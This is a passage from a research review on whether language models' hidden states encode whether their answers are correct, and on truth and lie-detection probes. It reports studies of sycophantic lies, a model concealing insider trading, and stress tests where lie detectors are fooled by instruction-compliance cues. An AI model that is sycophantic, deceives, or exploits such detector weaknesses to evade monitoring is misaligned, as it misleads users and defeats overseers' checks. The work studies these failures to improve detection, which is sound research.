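Models do seem to carry some signal for such tasks, though along a different direction. Probes trained on GSM8K were right about two thirds of the time, where chance appears to be 50 percent. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting, from the end of the prompt, whether a model's first attempt at a programming task will pass its tests, compared with 0.657 from prompt length alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses activations from 48 tokens into the reasoning of Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs the same layers several times. Among responses that had not yet stated an answer, a probe predicted the final result with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for surface features of the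 text. However, a language model fine-tuned to read the visible text predicted the result better, so across different questions, probing the activations had no clear advantage over reading the text.

The trivia direction's cutoff transfers to new subjects less well than its ranking. In Ministral 8B, the direction has an AUROC of 0.84 on questions about cities, but with the cutoff chosen on the trivia questions used for training, its accuracy is 0.50, no better than guessing. A direction and cutoff learned from questions about cities reach an accuracy of 0.77. Making a model decline when its score is low would therefore require some graded examples from the new subject to set the cutoff.

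### Rival predictors and "I don't know"

On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier outperforms the correctness direction in five of the six models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also tried a more flexible classifier, made of decision trees, on the same embeddings. It outperformed the direction in all six models, with AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.90. A classifier without access to the model's activations could therefore predict the model's successes better than this direction could, provided the questions were similar to those the classifier was trained on.

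Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reply that the text classifiers do badly on new datasets because they rely on superficial patterns. The decision trees did fall to between 0.52 and 0.62 on birth years. This interpretation is reasonable, but the text classifiers differ from the probe in both their source of information and their fitting method. Marks and Tegmark's experiments give some reason to think that difference of means can avoid cues that logistic regression would exploit. Fitting a difference-of-means direction to the text embeddings would show how much of the probe's advantage comes from the activations. Even then, the signal could reflect a property of the question, such as how famous the person is, and only a comparison with a peer probe could rule that out.

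The models' stated confidence generally predicted correctness less well than the correctness direction did. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked each model, before it answered a question, for the percentage chance that it would answer correctly. On TriviaQA these percentages had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.64, and on the four factual datasets they never beat the direction. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 0.50 on all four, perhaps because it is a base model that wasn't trained to follow such requests. The main exception was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on simple sums, where stated confidence scored 0.91 and the direction 0.84.

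Some models answered "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt hadn't offered this option. These questions tended to lie at the far negative end of the correctness direction, beyond those the model answered wrongly. On questions about birth years, Mistral 7B Instruct's highest-scoring right answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one of its highest-scoring wrong answers put A. A. Milne's birth ten years too late. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction also tracks confidence, and that a model says "I don't know" only when its confidence is very low.

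Part of this pattern may come from how Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built the direction. They counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so any such responses to the trivia questions contributed to the average for wrong answers, and the direction would point away from them to some extent. Fitting the direction without those questions would show whether "I don't know" responses still fall at the far end. The researchers didn't steer along the direction, so their results don't show that a low score makes a model decline to answer.

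## The view that recall probes read the question and the strength of association

A recall probe can be accurate without detecting anything the model knows about itself. It may detect only that a question is hard for every model, or that the model has retrieved something, whether or not it is the right thing. Sceptics think these two possibilities explain most of what recall probes do, including the probes of Tamoyan and colleagues and of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues.

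### What the question gives away

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) distinguishes question-side from model-side information, which Ashuach and colleagues call the public and private parts of an activation. Question-side information includes the question's topic and whether it calls for a yes or a no, and model-side information includes whether the model has stored the answer.

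The question alone can give a probe a lot of information about whether the model will answer correctly. LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 73 percent of the yes-or-no questions in Mintaka, a trivia dataset, but only 40 percent of those with a numerical answer. Questions like "How old is Barack Obama?" are prone to out-of-date answers. In another dataset, ParaRel, the only accepted answer to a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field is "physics", so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, although Bernoulli worked in both. A probe can learn from such cases that answers to questions about people's fields are often marked wrong.

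This kind of probe would be wrong about exceptions, where self-knowledge matters most. If a model knows little history but a lot about Abraham Lincoln, a probe that has learned only that the model is bad at history will predict failure on questions about Lincoln.

To measure the effect, Seo and colleagues trained a small neural network on activations from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct to predict which questions it would answer correctly. As an input-only baseline, they trained a second network on sentence embeddings from sBERT, a model with only 22.7 million parameters, which can represent a question's topic and form but stores few facts. Their estimate is

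model-side contribution ≈ AUROC from LLaMA's activations − AUROC from sBERT's embeddings

| Test questions | sBERT | LLaMA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same topics as in training | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, new topics, no yes-or-no or numerical questions | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| Explain (long answers), same topics | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
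| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

On ParaRel, the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.888, but an sBERT classifier with no access to LLaMA's activations achieves 84 percent of the probe's gain over chance. On new topics, the sBERT classifier achieves only 37 percent. The probe's own score also falls a lot on new topics, but its lead over sBERT doubles. The results for a LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters are similar, with a lead of 0.029 on familiar topics and 0.154 on new ones. So the question explains most, but not all, of the apparent self-knowledge in the 0.888 score.

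The subtraction gives only a rough estimate of how much the probe relies on information about LLaMA. If LLaMA's activations contain a trace of failed retrieval, and most of the failures are in history, then sBERT can predict some of them from the topic. The subtraction removes that overlap, so the estimate is too low. The estimate can also be too high, because sBERT is too small to encode which names are obscure. Any other large model might encode this, but the subtraction counts it as information about LLaMA.

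Even the model-side information may not require a probe. Seo and colleagues also told LLaMA to answer in one word, and used only the probabilities of its most likely first tokens to predict whether it would answer correctly. This measure had an AUROC of 0.731 on ParaRel's new topics and 0.755 on the restricted version of Mintaka, slightly better than the probe on both. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) argues that researchers should therefore not judge a hidden-state probe by its accuracy alone, but should check how much it adds to several output signals combined.

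For benchmarks with pre-written right and wrong answers, *PARALLAX* (2026) proposes an input-only baseline that compares the answers' wording. A probe that only matches this baseline gets no credit, although it may use different information to reach the same score.

### One predictor for many models

If difficulty is mostly shared across models, a different model should be able to predict a model's successes about as well as the model itself can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning language models to predict correctness from text, without using probes. The main dataset was MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Given only the question, Llama3-70B predicted its own successes with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2 percent accuracy.

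This tie is weak evidence about whether either model has better information. Llama3-70B answered 78.3 percent of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either model's predictions.

When Qwen and Llama were also given the response, Qwen was better at judging both its own answers and Llama's. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the right answers. That knowledge helps a model grade answers, but it has little to do with self-knowledge.

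Their other main experiment provides better evidence of shared difficulty. They trained Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models and compared it with predictors each trained on one model's records. All the predictors, including Qwen3-8B, received the question and the response.

| Model whose correctness is predicted | AUROC, predictor for that model | AUROC, shared predictor |
|---|---|---|
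| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini (not in the shared training data) | 0.853 | 0.876 |

The shared predictor did better every time, even on Phi-3-mini, which was not among the models used to train it. Part of its advantage may come from having about eight times as many training examples as each of the others. When the predictors were given only the question, the shared one was still about two percentage points more accurate, which suggests that the same questions tend to be hard for different models. It transferred less well to new datasets than to new models. On TriviaQA it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on that dataset, but its probabilities were badly calibrated until Xiao and colleagues corrected them.

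Xiao and colleagues conclude that predicting correctness is a skill that works across models and does not rely on introspection. Their results show that a model's own judgement, even after training, is not an especially good predictor of whether it will be correct, but they don't rule out a private signal in the activations. Ashuach and colleagues found that pairs of models are both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions, so an outside predictor can do well even if each model has some private information about the rest.

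### Why a model need not represent correctness

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared linear probes with text baselines on two different targets: whether the model will be right, and whether it will refuse to answer. The 784 questions cover well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ends. Each probe competes with the best of four classifiers that have no access to activations. The most generous of these also gets the question's topic and a human label for its expected difficulty. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-1.7B:

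| Prediction | Best baseline | Probe | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all questions | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Right answer, facts from before the cutoff | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Right answer, obscure facts only | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal instead of a wrong answer | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal instead of a wrong answer, later events only | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

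The activations add about three points or less when predicting correctness, which is within the variation between test runs. They clearly improve predictions of refusal, by 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B.

Kazei explains the contrast by what the two labels describe. Refusing is the model's own behavior, so just before the first word of a refusal, the activations must contain whatever will produce that word, which gives a probe something to find. In Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's direction corresponds mainly to the word "As", because the model's refusals nearly always begin with phrases like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Pushing the activations along this direction made the model open with such a phrase on all 30 questions it had originally answered wrongly. Only about a third of these responses became refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. So even the refusal signal seems to be mostly about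 how the response will begin.

Whether an answer is correct depends on both the model's output and the world. If a model correctly names a country's prime minister on Monday and a new one takes office overnight, the same answer is wrong on Tuesday, even though the model's activations are identical on both days. A model doesn't need to represent whether an answer matches the facts in order to produce it.

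This argument shows only that a correctness signal isn't guaranteed. Training could still give a model internal features that usually accompany right answers, and Kazei's results suggest that this happened in Llama 3.2 3B. On the trivia datasets PopQA and TriviaQA, the correctness probe for Llama beat the best text baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of Llama's margin remained after Kazei removed the questions Llama had refused to answer. Llama's probes also transferred well between datasets, while those for Qwen and Gemma did not.

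Model size doesn't explain the difference. Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B, yet its margin on PopQA was only 5.8 points. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage in Llama 3's training that taught it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly. This is plausible, but the model families differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the explanation by changing only that stage. The results do rule out the general claim that correctness probes on small models detect only what a text classifier could.

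### Tracking retrieval and tracking correctness

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, and not whether the answer is true. The difference shows up in only one of three cases:

| What the model does | A signal that tracks retrieval | A signal that tracks correctness |
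|---|---|---|
| Recalls the right fact | High | High |
| Follows a learned association to a wrong answer | High | Low |
| Recalls nothing useful and guesses | Low | Low |

Cheang and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of error with questions about birthplaces. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in training text, so a model may give Chicago as Obama's birthplace, when he was born in Honolulu. This is an associated hallucination, in which the answer depends heavily on the name in the question. The same model may have learned nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston and give Portland as her birthplace. This is an unassociated hallucination, in which the answer hardly depends on the name.

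They used this difference to sort the errors of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Their actual questions were about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth:

1. Let the model complete a prompt such as "The name of the father of [person] is", and compare its answer with Wikidata.
2. If the answer is wrong, run the prompt again with attention to the person's name blocked, so that later tokens can't use it.
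3. Measure how much the model's probabilities for the next token change.
4. Call the error associated if the change is larger than the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the original distribution, Q is the distribution after blocking, and M is the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x) / M(x))

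The divergence is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose that blocking Obama's name lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.80 to 0.05. If we treat all other answers as one, M is 0.425 for "Chicago" and 0.575 for the rest, and the divergence is about 0.48. If blocking Johnston's name lowers the probability of "Portland" from 0.10 to 0.05, the divergence is about 0.007. If the divergence averages 0.40 for correct answers, "Chicago" is an associated error and "Portland" is an unassociated one.

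LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The numbers for Mistral were similar.

Cheang and colleagues then followed the recall process through LLaMA's layers. In correct recall, the early layers gather information about the person at the name, attention in the middle layers carries it to the end of the prompt, and the upper layers turn it into an answer. Associated errors looked like correct answers at every stage:

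- At the name, activations were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers. For unassociated errors they were about 5 percent shorter in the middle layers.
- Attention carried a lot of information from the name to the end of the prompt for both correct answers and associated errors, and much less for unassociated errors.
- At the end of the prompt, activations for different people started out very similar, with an average cosine of about 0.9. By layer 25 this had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, as information about each person pulled the activations apart. For unassociated errors it fell only to about 0.5.

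The model's confidence followed the same pattern. The model concentrated its probability on a few answers when it was right or made an associated error, and spread its probability over many answers when it made an unassociated error.

This suggests that detectors should catch guesses but miss associated errors. Cheang and colleagues trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B were:

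| Source of the prediction | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the end of the prompt to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

In Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.63 and 0.92. Page views alone detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, so these errors are detectable in large part because the person is obscure, which can be measured without access to the model.

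The numbers also show how a probe could look like a correctness detector without being one. Of LLaMA's errors, 16 percent were associated. Imagine a signal that tracks only retrieval, so that it ranks every correct answer above every unassociated error but can't separate correct answers from associated errors at all. Because the AUROC is an average over pairs, its score on all errors together would be

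0.84 × 1.0 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.92

Reporting only a single AUROC of 0.92 would hide a complete failure on associated errors. This failure would matter more for questions about famous people. For the least popular third or so of the names, 94 percent of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and only 1 percent were associated errors. For the most popular group, 34 percent were unassociated errors and 14 percent were associated errors, so nearly three in ten errors were associated.

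Training the model to refuse had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers. It then refused 82 percent of new questions of that kind, but only 28 percent of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5 percent it refused of those it had answered correctly. Training it on associated errors instead raised refusals on questions that had led to such errors only to 33 percent.

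This evidence is partly circular. Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors as those that depend on the name more than the average correct answer does, so we would expect these errors and correct answers to have similar attention patterns. They acknowledge this, and regard their tests at the name and at the end of the prompt as independent support. But these tests aren't fully independent, because information about the person reaches the end of the prompt mainly through attention. Errors selected for resembling correct answers in one respect will probably resemble them in others.

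The activations may still contain some information about associated errors. The last-token probe scored 0.69, well above chance, while answer probability and page views did no better than guessing. The probe may be detecting a weak correctness signal, or it may be detecting which kind of fact the prompt asks for, if associated errors are more common for, say, birth dates than for spouses.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, avoided the selection problem by setting the strength of the associations, so their results are better evidence that strong associations make errors harder to detect. They invented 20,000 people and trained small GPT-2-like models on their biographies. A person's surname determined an attribute such as their birthplace with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but most, including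 linear probes, did badly when it reached 0.9. The same happened when they continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model, on invented people.

### How far association strength is evidence of reliability

One reply is that tracking retrieval still helps track reliability, since strong associations in a model's training data are often there because they are true. People seem to use a similar cue. Seo and colleagues cite the psychologist Asher Koriat's theory that our feeling of knowing an answer depends on how much comes to mind and how easily, before we have checked whether any of it is right.

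The practical benefit can be large. In Cheang and colleagues' data, only 29 percent of LLaMA's answers were correct. If a detector removed all the unassociated errors and nothing else, 71 percent of the remaining answers would be correct. A system that looked up answers to the removed questions would avoid most of the model's mistakes, even though the detector didn't measure correctness itself.

But a cue can be reliable on average and still be useless for finding the exceptions. Suppose 100 people have surnames ending in "-kov", and 90 of them were born in Russia. A model that relies only on surnames answers "Russia" every time with 90 percent confidence. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but is the same for right and wrong answers, so its AUROC is 0.5. Suppose we add 100 people whose surnames reveal little, and the model answers with 10 percent confidence and is right about 10 of them.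 Counting ties as half, the AUROC over all 200 people is 0.90, though within each group it is still 0.5. The model's confidence distinguishes strong associations from weak ones but can't identify the people whose birthplaces break the pattern.

Something similar seems to happen with real facts. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They grouped the questions by how often the entities in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. As this overlap increased, linear probes and every other detector they tried got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the group with the most overlap, most detectors did barely better than chance. Models, including GPT-5, also gave more confident and more consistent answers when the overlap was greater, even when the answers were wrong. Association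 strength can therefore help a system decide when to look something up, but it does little to catch wrong answers that are strongly associated with the question in the training data.

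## Whether a general truth direction lies beneath the failures

Orgad and colleagues took failed transfer as a sign of several separate truth signals, as did Azizian and colleagues. Poulis and colleagues found that transfer also depends on the layer, the task and the instructions. Ying and colleagues reply that narrow directions can exist alongside a general one. Their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis is that models have both, as well as directions that work for some kinds of statement but not others.

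### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated most of the statements, and the researchers removed the poor ones by hand. Definitional statements are true because of what words mean ("A triangle has three sides"), while empirical ones describe the world. Logical statements follow from rules of inference or arithmetic, and fictional ones are true within a story ("Peter Pan can fly"). For ethical truth, the user describes an action and the reply is either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

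Two more datasets contain lies told in conversation. To build the sycophantic one, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU, then asked again after a message in which a supposed expert gave an answer. They counted the response as a lie if the model dropped its original answer to agree with the expert. In the honest comparison, the expert favours the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't separate them by detecting agreement.

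In the expectation-inverted dataset, the user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user expects falsehoods, a true statement counts as a lie and a false one as honest.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. The probes also transferred well among the five kinds of truth. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements reached 0.99 on empirical ones. Detecting negation may explain part of this performance, because Gemini made the false statements by rewriting true ones, sometimes by adding "not" or "no". But it can't be the whole explanation, because many false statements instead swap a name or a number, and the probes also transferred well to and from the ethical data, where "not" appears in the true reply for some actions and in the false reply for others.

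Probes trained on ordinary statements scored only about 0.55 on the two sets of lies. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance. Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best narrower probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one dataset at a time fails to find it. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

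The score of 0.28 depends on labeling true statements as lies. Swapping the two labels in the training data would reverse the probe's direction and turn 0.28 into 0.72, so this probe transferred moderately well when judged by literal truth.

### Why ordinary cosines mislead

Most pairs of probe directions in these experiments had ordinary cosines near zero, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues therefore compared probe directions a and b with a version that takes account of how the test data varies:

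weighted cosine = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Llama's activations have 8,192 coordinates, but nearly all the variation in these datasets lies along fewer than 200 directions, and the weighted cosine gives the other directions little weight.

Suppose activations have two coordinates that vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. Two probes have the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3).

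ordinary cosine = (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8

weighted cosine = (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83

The probes are nearly opposite by ordinary cosine similarity, but they rank most statements in much the same way because the first coordinate dominates both scores. For example, a statement at (10, 1) scores 13 on the first probe and 7 on the second, and a statement at (−10, 1) scores −7 and −13.

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Ying and colleagues calculated it between each transferred probe and a probe trained on the target dataset. This gave the R² (share of variation explained) of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

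Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, later proved why the fit is so close. Let s be the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, divided by the typical spread of scores within each class. If the classes are the same size, their scores are bell-shaped, and the target's own probe separates them very well, then

AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

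weighted cosine ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. When s is 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the weighted cosine is 0.45. When s is 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both flatten out at about the same rate as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. The R² was at least 0.93 in Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, even on tasks unrelated to truth, such as classifying text by gender. It fell to 0.79 when the reference probes used difference of means.

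The 0.98 therefore reflects how linear probes behave in general and does little to support a truthfulness spectrum. It weakens arguments based on low cosines, but not the evidence of failed transfer, which Azizian and colleagues measured directly. The weighted cosine also cannot predict whether a probe will work on a new kind of statement until someone has labelled examples of it, because calculating the cosine requires a probe trained on those examples.

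### Removing the general directions first

To look for general and narrow directions separately, Ying and colleagues used a procedure with two stages:

1. Train a probe on all the datasets together, remove its direction from every activation, and train again on what is left. Repeat this several times, then do the same for groups of datasets that still share a signal.
2. Take the activations that remain and train probes on one dataset at a time.

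The accuracy of the first direction from stage 1 ranged from 85 percent on logical statements to 100 percent on a test in which a model conceals insider trading. The next few directions also worked across all the datasets. The directions from stage 2 did well on their own dataset but performed close to chance on most others.

The stage 2 directions show that something specific to each dataset separates true statements from false ones, but it need not be a notion of truth. For instance, it could be a quirk of how Gemini wrote false logical statements. The stage 1 directions are also ambiguous, because a joint probe can add up separate signals from different datasets. If each dataset has several such signals, the next probe can add up another set after the first direction is removed.

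In a second, more informative erasure experiment, Ying and colleagues removed everything that a linear probe could use to classify one kind of truth, then trained new probes on the other kinds. Each new probe was still perfect on the kind it was trained on, but now transferred to some kinds and failed on others. If all the transfer depended on one shared direction, removing it should have ended transfer everywhere. They then used the transfer scores from before and after each erasure to fit a model of which datasets share directions. The fitted model gave the most capacity to directions shared by three to six datasets, and none of its directions was common to all of them. These results suggest several overlapping signals rather than the general direction that the paper defends.

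### The steering test

Ying and colleagues also tested whether these directions affect what a model says, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 1,024 questions from a verified version of SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

difference = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after steering. An increase means that the model favours the correct answer more strongly.

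The 14 narrow directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small: if the correct answer was originally 4 times as probable as the wrong one, a typical narrow direction would change that ratio to about 4.2, and the general direction would change it to about 3.7. Both effects were larger on questions where the model already gave the correct answer a much higher probability, so steering mostly changed the model's confidence and rarely changed which answer it chose.

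The test favoured the narrow directions, since SimpleQA asks for facts and most of those directions came from factual statements. The general direction also had to fit the sycophantic data, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Still, if the model used one truth signal for everything, pushing along it should presumably help with plain facts. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of narrow ones, a sum that a probe can read but the model doesn't use.

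### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Developers train a base model to predict text, then give it further training, called post-training, to make it a helpful assistant. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lies in the base and chat versions of each model. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, but 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. In two Qwen models, the similarity between the probe directions also fell after post-training, but only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights.

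Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but other evidence makes that doubtful. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement fell from 39 percent in Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5 percent in Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base model. Yet the attention heads that responded most to a user's false belief were still largely the same ones that responded most to false statements in general. Pandey also trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B chat models to be less sycophantic. Sycophancy fell by 93 percent in Mistral and 46 percent in Gemma, while transfer between sycophancy probes and truth probes hardly changed. So a model can become much less sycophantic without its truth and sycophancy signals moving closer together.

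Pandey's transfer results also differ considerably from those of Ying and colleagues, probably because the two studies measured different things. Pandey's probes, trained on sycophancy data, scored 0.83 to 0.85 on true and false statements in Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model replied, and compared users who were right with users who were wrong. A probe can succeed at this by detecting that the user has said something false, which is close to what an ordinary truth probe does. Ying and colleagues averaged activations over the tokens of the reply, where a probe must detect whether the model has abandoned its own answer.

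Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found little overlap between their sycophancy direction and earlier "truthful" directions, and concluded that the two involve related but distinct mechanisms. Pandey replies that the same heads can take part in two tasks while writing in different directions. When models agreed with users about matters of opinion, the heads involved overlapped with those for factual errors, but the directions were nearly at right angles. Shared heads are therefore weak evidence for a shared truth direction.

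### What a probe trained on everything has found

Even if all the datasets share a signal, that signal might not be truth. In this simplified example, one coordinate represents whether a response is true, and the other represents whether it does what the user asked. The labels come from Ying and colleagues.

| Request and response | True? | Does what the user asked? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a fact, states a truth | +1 | +1 | honest |
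| Asked for a fact, states a falsehood | −1 | −1 | lie |
| Asked to act dishonest, states a falsehood | −1 | +1 | honest |
| Asked to act dishonest, states a truth | +1 | −1 | lie |

A difference-of-means probe trained on the first two rows has a direction proportional to (1, 1). It gives both of the last two rows a score of zero, so it performs at chance on them, much like the real probes at 0.55. Across all four rows, honest responses average (0, 1) and lies average (0, −1), so a probe trained on all four classifies every row correctly without using truth. Training on the same activations with labels based on literal truth would give a probe that uses only the first coordinate.

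Real activations are messier, and compliance can't explain success on the sycophantic data, where the model agrees with the user either way. But there is good evidence that probes pick up compliance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which the right answer breaks a formatting rule. If the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, "(13)" is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]" is wrong but follows it. In Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes tested ranked the wrong answers that followed the rule as more truthful, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception was a probe that its designers had deliberately reversed.

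They then trained a probe to separate truth from compliance, using simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, in affirmative and negated form. They added yes-or-no questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, and labelled every answer by whether it was literally true.

The main test used 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. The model answered each question once as itself and once as the persona, and von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that it answered correctly as itself. In the stricter version of the test, they placed both answers after the same persona prompt, so that the prompt gave no clue to which was true. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

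| Training data | Personas, original prompts | Personas, same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Similar statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts stated under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| The new probe's data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

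The perfect score on the compliance test was expected because the training data targeted that problem. The 0.976 is more impressive because no persona appeared in the training data and the questions covered many other subjects. The new probe also stayed at or above 0.90 on the persona tests in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. These results are the best evidence so far that these models have a direction for literal truth that stays accurate when they are saying something other than the truth. However, the evidence covers only simple facts that the models know, and the personas set truth against instructions in much the same way as the training questions did.

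A probe can also pass tests like these and still fail on others. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the compliance test and two similar ones, but it scored 0.171 on personas with the same prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that more misleading cues remain to be found.

When a model obeys an instruction to say something false, Ying and colleagues label the response honest, while von Klinski and colleagues label it a lie. Both groups found probes in Llama 3.3 70B that fit their own labels, so a probe's success on all of its training data can't show which labeling, if either, matches the model's own notion of truth.

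The better test is again to leave a whole kind of truth or lie out of the training data. If a probe trained on everything except sycophancy scored far above 0.55 on sycophantic lies, that would be strong evidence for a shared signal. If it stayed near 0.55 however many other kinds the training data included, the joint probe would look more like a sum of separate signals. It would also help to reverse the labels in a random half of the datasets and retrain the joint probe. If it still did well, that would be because of the number of signals available, not anything the datasets share.

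Results from such tests are mixed. Azizian and colleagues' probe did poorly on the task they left out. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) is more encouraging. Its difference-of-means probe, trained on over 40 datasets, beat two baselines on seven of eight datasets from new tasks. But Azizian and colleagues set a harder standard, which was to match a probe trained on the new task.

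More varied training data doesn't always help. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that combining fabrications, exaggerations and omissions may blur the signal. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends specialised deception probes, because in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct different datasets needed different system prompts during training. These results bear more on deception than on truth, because a model can deceive by omission without saying anything false, and a truth direction would then have nothing to detect.

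### A sentence that no probe can classify

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma argues that no probe can be right about every sentence. The argument adapts a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define truth for all its own sentences. A probe is wrong however it classifies the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If it classifies the sentence as false, the sentence is true, and if it classifies the sentence as true, the sentence is false.

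Allowing scores between 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem. A score of 0.5 might work for "This sentence is not true", but "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" brings the problem back. Jansma also tested the idea on Qwen3.5-4B with a small probe that was 94 percent accurate on 36 ordinary test sentences. The probe's scores on the self-referring paradoxes followed no sensible pattern, though it correctly classified "This sentence is written in English".

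The argument is sound, but it applies to any classifier that a sentence can describe, linear or not, so it isn't specific to directions. It also doesn't affect whether one direction covers cities, arithmetic and sycophantic answers, because none of those statements is about the probe's own score. Jansma accepts that truth probes can still be useful and points out that undecidable statements have not seriously held back mathematics.

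## Whether a model's own states say more than another model's

If another model's activations predict a model's correctness as well as the model's own activations do, a correctness probe has probably detected only that the question is hard, which is not self-knowledge. Seo et al. and Xiao et al. found that outside predictors can predict a model's correctness about as well as its own states do. Ashuach et al. suspect that such comparisons can miss information that only the model's own states contain, and they designed a test to find it.

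### Predicting one model's answers from another's activations

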